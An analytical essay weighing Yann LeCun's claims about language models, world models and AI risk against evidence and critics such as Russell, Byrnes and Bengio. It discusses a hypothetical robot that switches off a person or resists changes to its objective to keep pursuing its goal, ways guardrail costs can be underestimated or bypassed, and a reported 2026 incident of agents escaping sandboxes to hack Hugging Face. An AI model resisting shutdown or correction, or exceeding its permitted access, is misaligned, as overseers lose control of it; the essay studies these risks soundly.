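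LeCun once made a prediction that is easy to check. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions a year after LeCun's prediction.

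The exact question stopped being a fair test once a transcript of the interview was online, because the transcript explains the answer. But GPT-4's success went beyond one memorised sentence, and Fridman's 2024 interview contains a plausible account of how a model could learn such things. People joke and complain about cups they have knocked over, so a model can piece the physics together from millions of passing remarks, even if nobody writes down that cups fall. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn about the world is not in text. He may be right about much of it, such as how hard to push a table before the cup on it tips over. But he was wrong about the pushed table, which he had picked as an obvious example of something text could not teach.

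### Do language models only react?

In the Brown lecture, LeCun divides agents into two kinds, corresponding to his Mode-1 and Mode-2, and puts agents built on LLMs in the reactive kind, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". In his conversation with Manyika, however, he says that some systems do reason through search, in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate network rates them and picks the best. He calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs" and their search "very primitive" because it takes place among strings of tokens rather than in an abstract representation space.

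The two statements are consistent only if "LLM" means a network that produces one answer, token by token, with nothing added. In 2024 LeCun argued that such a network reasons poorly because it uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. But a model can use more computation on a harder question by writing more tokens. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to do this, so that they try an approach in writing, check it and abandon it if it fails. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun called this written reasoning "a very, very inefficient way" of approaching the real thing, which may well be true but doesn't mean that it isn't reasoning.

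In 2024 he also predicted that many dialogue systems would learn to plan their answers within a few years, but that their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Systems did gain this ability, but he has so far been wrong about the design, since the reasoning models that followed still write one token at a time.

LLMs show some evidence of planning even without written reasoning. LeCun said in 2024 that a person thinks of an answer before choosing the words, largely independently of whether they will be in French or English, while an LLM produces one word after another without planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model had already activated a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end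 it. Suppressing that representation made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The model also used many of the same internal features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Planning a rhyme a few words ahead is modest, but LeCun said these models don't do this kind of planning.

Mathematics is a harder test. LeCun's 2023 slides list "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive LLMs are not good for. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes a description of the construction as "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

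A proof requires a long chain of steps that all hold, whereas a counterexample can be a single object found by luck. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a needle.

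The models could not have copied this proof from their training data, because nobody had found one. This is a substantial point in their favour, since LeCun himself defines intelligence by success at unfamiliar tasks. He could reply that such systems are not pure LLMs because they search. But then his claim would no longer cover the systems that companies build, and it couldn't be used to predict how far those systems will go. He would be left with the narrower claim that searching through abstract representations will work better than searching through text.

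LeCun's main reply, as he told Gamble, is that language models work in coding and mathematics because there "the mere manipulation of symbols" is the substrate of reasoning. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he went further and said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Jo reports that at the same event he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained. He often adds that no car has taught itself to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can.

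This point has some merit. Mathematics is unusually well suited to planning because the rules determine exactly what follows from each step, a computer can check the result, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. A kitchen offers none of these advantages. Success in mathematics therefore refutes the claim that language models cannot reason or plan, but it provides little evidence about whether they can handle the physical world.

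Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tested this more directly in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement to Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, unless a system can do most of these tasks without such prediction. But even in simulation, the model failed far too often to be trusted with household chores.

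The lack of household robots is also weaker evidence against LLMs specifically than LeCun suggests. A ten-year-old who loads a dishwasher for the first time has had ten years of practice at handling objects. JEPA robots can't clear a dinner table either. So far, the lack of household robots shows that physical skill is hard for every approach, but it doesn't show which approach will succeed first.

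### Do they lack a world model?

The other arguments rest on the claim that language models have no model of the world to plan with. In the strong form of this claim, LeCun calls them "completely incapable." *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him making a weaker claim, that LLMs do not *reliably* understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. The evidence bears very differently on these two claims.

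*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, bears on the strong form. It proves that we can recover a model of a sufficiently general agent's environment by observing the agent's choices. The robot on a line from the first section shows how. Suppose it is on ice, where a step sometimes turns into a skid, and we want to recover the probability of a skid from its choices. We offer it two goals: take 100 steps and skid at most r times, or take 100 steps and skid more than r times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. As we raise r from zero, a competent robot will at some point switch from "more than r" to "at most r". If it switches at about 30, it is acting as if the probability of a skid is about 0.3.

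Richens and colleagues put a bound on the error of this estimate. If p is the true probability, n is the greatest number of stages in the goals the agent can pursue, and its chance of success is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, then

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent optimizing only for the immediate result of each action needs no such model.

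The proof supports LeCun's claim that general intelligence needs a predictive model, but it weakens his case against LLMs because it does not depend on the agent's architecture. It applies even to agents that have no module labelled "world model", do not learn from video, and do not search over actions when they decide. A language model that became good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks would therefore contain a world model, even if its designers had not intended it to. So LeCun cannot infer that LLMs lack a world model just because nobody built one into them.

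The theorem doesn't show that today's LLMs have a world model. It requires an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change, and an agent that can see the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents. And the agent must do nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a given length, which no current language model does in the physical world. LeCun can even use the result to support his thesis, since an agent that keeps failing at long physical tasks may be failing because its model of them is poor.

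In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, yet they could read the contents of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of under 2%. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had built a representation of the game's state from text-like data alone and used it to make its predictions.

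Such a representation can still be badly flawed. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks almost always produced legal turns and found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those turns, it contained streets that could not exist, some of them running over others. Forcing detours at 1% of turns cut one network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wandering handled detours much better than those trained on sensible routes. Klindt and colleagues found a similar pattern with JEPA, which recovered a robot arm's joint angles poorly from purposeful movement.

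In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions well. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to extend orbits without learning Newton's law.

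This is good evidence for LeCun's weak claim, that accurate prediction of a sequence does not guarantee a reliable model of what produced it. But the networks in these experiments were small and trained on a single kind of data, so they are only a rough guide to what a 2026 frontier model contains. The fault also occurs outside language models, as when LeWorldModel mostly failed to push its block once the background changed colour. A fairer comparison would give a language model and a JEPA agent the same unfamiliar physical task and the same amount of practice, then change something that matters, such as the weight of the block.

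## Does the thesis support LeCun's view that AI poses little risk of catastrophe?

Three researchers shared the 2018 Turing Award, and LeCun is the only one who is not deeply worried about AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies the words "zero concerns" to human extinction, but LeCun used them about a recent run of incidents in which AI agents acted on real computer systems without permission.

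LeCun's confidence rests on four premises. He thinks today's LLMs are not on the path to human-level AI. He expects the planning agents that replace them to be controllable, because they will take only actions that satisfy their guardrails, which are terms in their objective that penalise predicted unsafe states. He holds that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. And he expects engineers to make AI safe step by step, as they did with aircraft.

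Only the premise about guardrails comes directly from the thesis, since an agent must predict the results of its actions before it can reject the dangerous ones. The premise about LLMs also depends on the claim that they cannot learn to plan, and their recent results in mathematics have weakened that claim. The other two premises don't depend on the thesis, since someone could agree that prediction is the essence of intelligence and still expect a good planner to seek power, or expect the first serious accident to be too big to learn from.

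Even if LLMs are a dead end, that only delays the risk. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun said that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, and that people should welcome this. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* reports that in 2026 he called it still far off. If the shorter estimate is right, the guardrails have to work within about a decade.

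### How the guardrails would work

In the Harvard lecture, LeCun divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he calls immutable. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

F = C_task(s[T]) + G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[T])

where G is the guardrail cost and T is the last step of the plan. Because G applies to every predicted state, a robot carrying a knife to the kitchen would pay for swinging it past a child on the way, even if the knife ended up safely in its drawer. In a hierarchical plan, each level has guardrails of its own.

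LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers control LLMs' behavior mostly by training them further on examples and ratings, and he says in LeCun and Manyika that there will always be a long tail of prompts that this training did not cover. A planner with a good world model could reject a dangerous action that it was never trained to avoid, because it would predict the result. This is a substantial advantage if the world model and the guardrail are both right.

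Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a penalty of 1 or a long route with a penalty of 3. The long route is safe, but the robot has a 0.5 chance of hurting someone on the short one. The guardrail raises each route's penalty by 10 times the predicted chance of harm.

| Predicted chance of harm | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 | Long route |
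| 0.1 (too low) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | Short route |

In the second row, the guardrail works as designed, but the robot still takes a route with a 50% chance of hurting someone. Such errors are likely with current JEPA models, which can fail at a familiar task when the background changes colour.

The example's penalty for harm is also too low, which better prediction would not fix. The robot takes the short route whenever 1 + 10p is less than 3, so it accepts any chance of harm below 20% to save two units of travel. Raising the penalty from 10 to 200 lowers that limit to 1%, and the robot would then take the long route even with the mistaken prediction of 0.1. But no penalty helps if the model predicts no harm at all, or if the harm falls outside the guardrail's definition, as parking across a fire exit would if the guardrail counted only collisions with people.

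LeCun also mentions planning for the worst case instead of the average. This would protect people on the short route as long as the model recognised that harm was possible there. But if some harm is conceivable on both routes, the worst case adds 10 to each route's total, and the robot again chooses the short route because its total is lower, at 11 against 13.

Two details of the 2022 architecture also weaken the promise of safety by construction. First, LeCun writes the intrinsic cost as a weighted sum, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, and the configurator sets the weights, so it could reduce a guardrail's weight almost to zero for a particular task. Designers could prevent this by not letting the configurator change the guardrail weights. The second gap is harder to close, because the agent's reactive Mode-1 actions bypass the cost and so no guardrail checks them.

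### Would a planner resist being switched off?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate others. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, objected in a long Facebook exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

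Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot has a 99% chance of delivering the coffee if it ignores the person and a 100% chance if it presses the button. Its best plan is therefore to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. The robot has no fear of death and no wish for power, so the point about evolution does not answer Russell. Almost any other goal would also give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve very little once it is off, and researchers call this instrumental convergence.

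LeCun replied that this would matter only in a world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He is right in Russell's toy world, because if the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button carries a penalty of 5, the robot leaves the person alone.

A capable planner has many ways to avoid being switched off. It could lock the door or talk the person out of it. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot might put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that researchers were trying to avoid that too. Designers could penalize anything that makes the robot harder to switch off, but they would have to define the penalty well enough to cover tricks they had not thought of.

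LeCun also answered that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives. This is true of an errand, but not of a job with no end, such as running a power grid. He also argued that a second AI built only to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. This would work only if the defenders noticed the problem in time and had sound objectives themselves.

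LeCun's most practical answer was that people can change a machine's objective when it misbehaves. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the example supported his own argument, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction. By the end of the exchange, he accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so objectives must be updatable. But he disputed the risk of accidentally building a system that was badly designed, impossible to correct and powerful enough to threaten humanity.

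This answer is hard to reconcile with his later design, in which neither learning nor "external modifications" may change the intrinsic cost. Designers could still replace the cost between versions, but a planner that foresees the replacement will evaluate it using the cost it has now. A robot that values only coffee, and learns that its owners plan to make it value tea, will predict a future with less coffee and have a reason to stop them. The design therefore needs a separate guardrail to protect people's ability to correct the machine.

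Russell's argument is more relevant to the agent LeCun designed around his thesis in 2022 than to the AI systems he was defending in 2019. LeCun said in 2019 that those systems were not autonomous, because they were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out the task without referring to it, so they could not come up with a new strategy. His 2022 agent uses its objective every time it plans, so it could come up with new strategies, including finding the button.

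But Russell's example does not establish that disaster is likely. It assumes that pressing the button has no downside and is certain to work, whereas Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky for any robot they can fight back against. Researchers have since tried to prove more general results about when agents seek power, but the philosopher Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. There is still an incentive that designers have to counter, and LeCun's premise that intelligence brings no drive to dominate does not help them do that.

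### What should the cost contain?

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's 2022 architecture might work, but argues that nobody knows how to design an intrinsic cost that would keep such a machine under control.

Some of the drives LeCun suggests increase the risk. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and one driven by curiosity has a reason to escape people who make it do dull work. Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives.

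LeCun also proposes social drives, such as taking pleasure in people's joy and disliking their pain, but describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes guesses how an engineer would build them. People would score video clips for how happy the humans in them look, a network would learn to predict the scores, and the engineer would freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. A machine could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin.

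The frozen network may give wrong estimates for scenes unlike the clips it was trained on. The critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost from past experience, may also be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. In that case the agent optimizes something other than its intrinsic cost, even if the designers wrote that cost perfectly.

Planning makes both problems worse, because the planner searches for plans with low estimated risk and so tends to find those whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the delivery robot can take any of 100 short routes, each with a true 0.5 chance of harm. Its model predicts this chance correctly for a route 98% of the time and otherwise predicts 0.1. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the model underestimates the risk of at least one route. The robot will then choose a route that is five times as likely to cause harm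 as the model predicted.

One remedy is to penalise plans that are unlike anything in the agent's experience. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but that the obvious versions would severely limit the agent's ability to learn and invent. The conflict is especially sharp for LeCun. He defines intelligence as the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, so his agents would be most useful in the situations where their predictions and guardrails had been tested least.

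A reader commented on the post that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help with unfamiliar scenes, but said it creates a new problem, because the representations change as the world model learns while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. A term that once responded to human pain could come to respond to something else without anyone editing it.

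LeCun gave a partial answer in the 2019 exchange, where he said that an autonomous machine would need a trainable part in its objective so that its handlers could teach it to behave, much as parents teach children. This is more flexible than a fixed list of rules, but it relies more on learned costs, which are what Byrnes worries about. Byrnes was criticising his own guess at a design that LeCun had only sketched, and he concedes that a solution probably exists, since humans have drives and are often kind.

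### Does the comparison with aircraft hold?

Byrnes wants researchers to solve this problem before they build the rest of the machine, but LeCun thinks that is the wrong order. *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology* quotes him comparing calls to control superhuman AI to urgently asking in 1925 how to control airliners that cross oceans at near the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jets safe before inventing the turbojet, and he says we should have a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before we try to control superhuman AI.

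LeCun is right that detailed safety work needs a design to examine. But he published one in 2022, and Byrnes's objections are about specific modules in it. Researchers can ask what the machine's cost function should contain before the machine is finished.

The comparison also assumes that accidents are small enough to survive and obvious enough to learn from. When the early jetliners LeCun mentioned lost their wings, investigators could study the wreckage and the manufacturer could change the next aircraft. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, replied in the same exchange that mistakes do more harm as systems gain power, and that more intelligent systems are better at exploiting gaps in their rules, so people may get little warning. He suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to risk humanity on the remaining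 0.1%. The record of aviation is good evidence that engineers can reduce ordinary accidents, including most of those that household robots would cause, but it is much weaker evidence that they could fix a system able to hide its faults or prevent its own repair.

Bengio also raised the danger that someone might deliberately build or release a harmful AI. Guardrails do little against this. LeCun wants machines that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, which is reassuring only if those people mean well. He strongly advocates open-source AI, and anyone who can edit the code can delete a guardrail, even one that the agent cannot change through its own learning. In 2019 he proposed using AI systems to police other AI systems, which might limit the damage but would be a separate protection from the guardrails.

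### Prediction without goals

Bengio has since drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar view of prediction. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares it to the laws of physics, which predict outcomes without favoring any. The Scientist AI's training data would mark verified facts differently from people's claims, so that users could ask what the system holds to be true and not just what a person would say. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he is now "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible.

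Bengio's proposal is, in LeCun's terms, close to a world model with no actor and no cost module. The thesis that prediction is the essence of intelligence therefore supports Bengio's proposal at least as well as LeCun's, because it implies that most of the intelligence is in the world model, which has no goals.

LeCun rejected Bengio's idea of a Scientist AI without goals in a February 2026 post, which the blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He doubts that any system can do anything useful without an objective. He wrote that AI should have goals and that by construction it "must" fulfil them and obey its guardrails. His objection is too strong, because a weather model has no objective and its forecasts are still useful. He has a better case if he means systems that act. People will want robots and software agents, and anyone could turn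 a Scientist AI into a planner by asking it to predict the outcomes of many actions and carrying out the best one.

Because people want agents, Bengio proposes using the predictor as a guardrail that checks their proposed actions. This could repair part of LeCun's design. Suppose a second predictor, with its own independent 2% error rate, must also approve the delivery robot's route. The chance that both predictors underestimate the danger of the same route at least once in 100 routes is about 4%, compared with 87% for one predictor alone. But if the two predictors learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, the second adds no protection.

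### The agents of 2026

In the same post, LeCun agreed with Bengio that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe". He thinks they are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. World Economic Forum (2026) quotes Bengio giving a different reason, that current AIs "have goals that we did not put in". LeCun can call LLMs unsafe without worrying about extinction only because he also thinks they are too limited to cause it.

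In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

Others partly agree with this diagnosis. Forlini reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". LeCun also told her that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher has named this weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. So someone can agree with LeCun about the cause and still expect serious damage.

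But a leak in the sandbox explains only how an agent got out, not why it then did something harmful. If OpenAI's agents were doing what people asked, as LeCun says, they were pursuing the task at the expense of limits their developers also wanted them to respect. Russell warned about this pattern in 2019. Sandboxes also help mainly in tests, because an agent needs access to real systems to do useful work on them.

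LeCun's low-risk view is much weaker if LLM-based agents are already capable planners. Engineers would not have the time he expected, and the guardrails he counts on would be missing, because these agents have no separate cost module that checks every predicted state. By his own account, nobody can make them safe by construction. Developers can add monitors and restrict access, but those are the kinds of safeguard that failed in 2026. He could answer that such agents are still limited because they cannot handle the physical world, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need physical skills to do so.

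LeCun could also say that developers should replace LLMs with objective-driven systems. This may be a good way to reduce the risk, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low while companies continue to build and deploy LLM agents.
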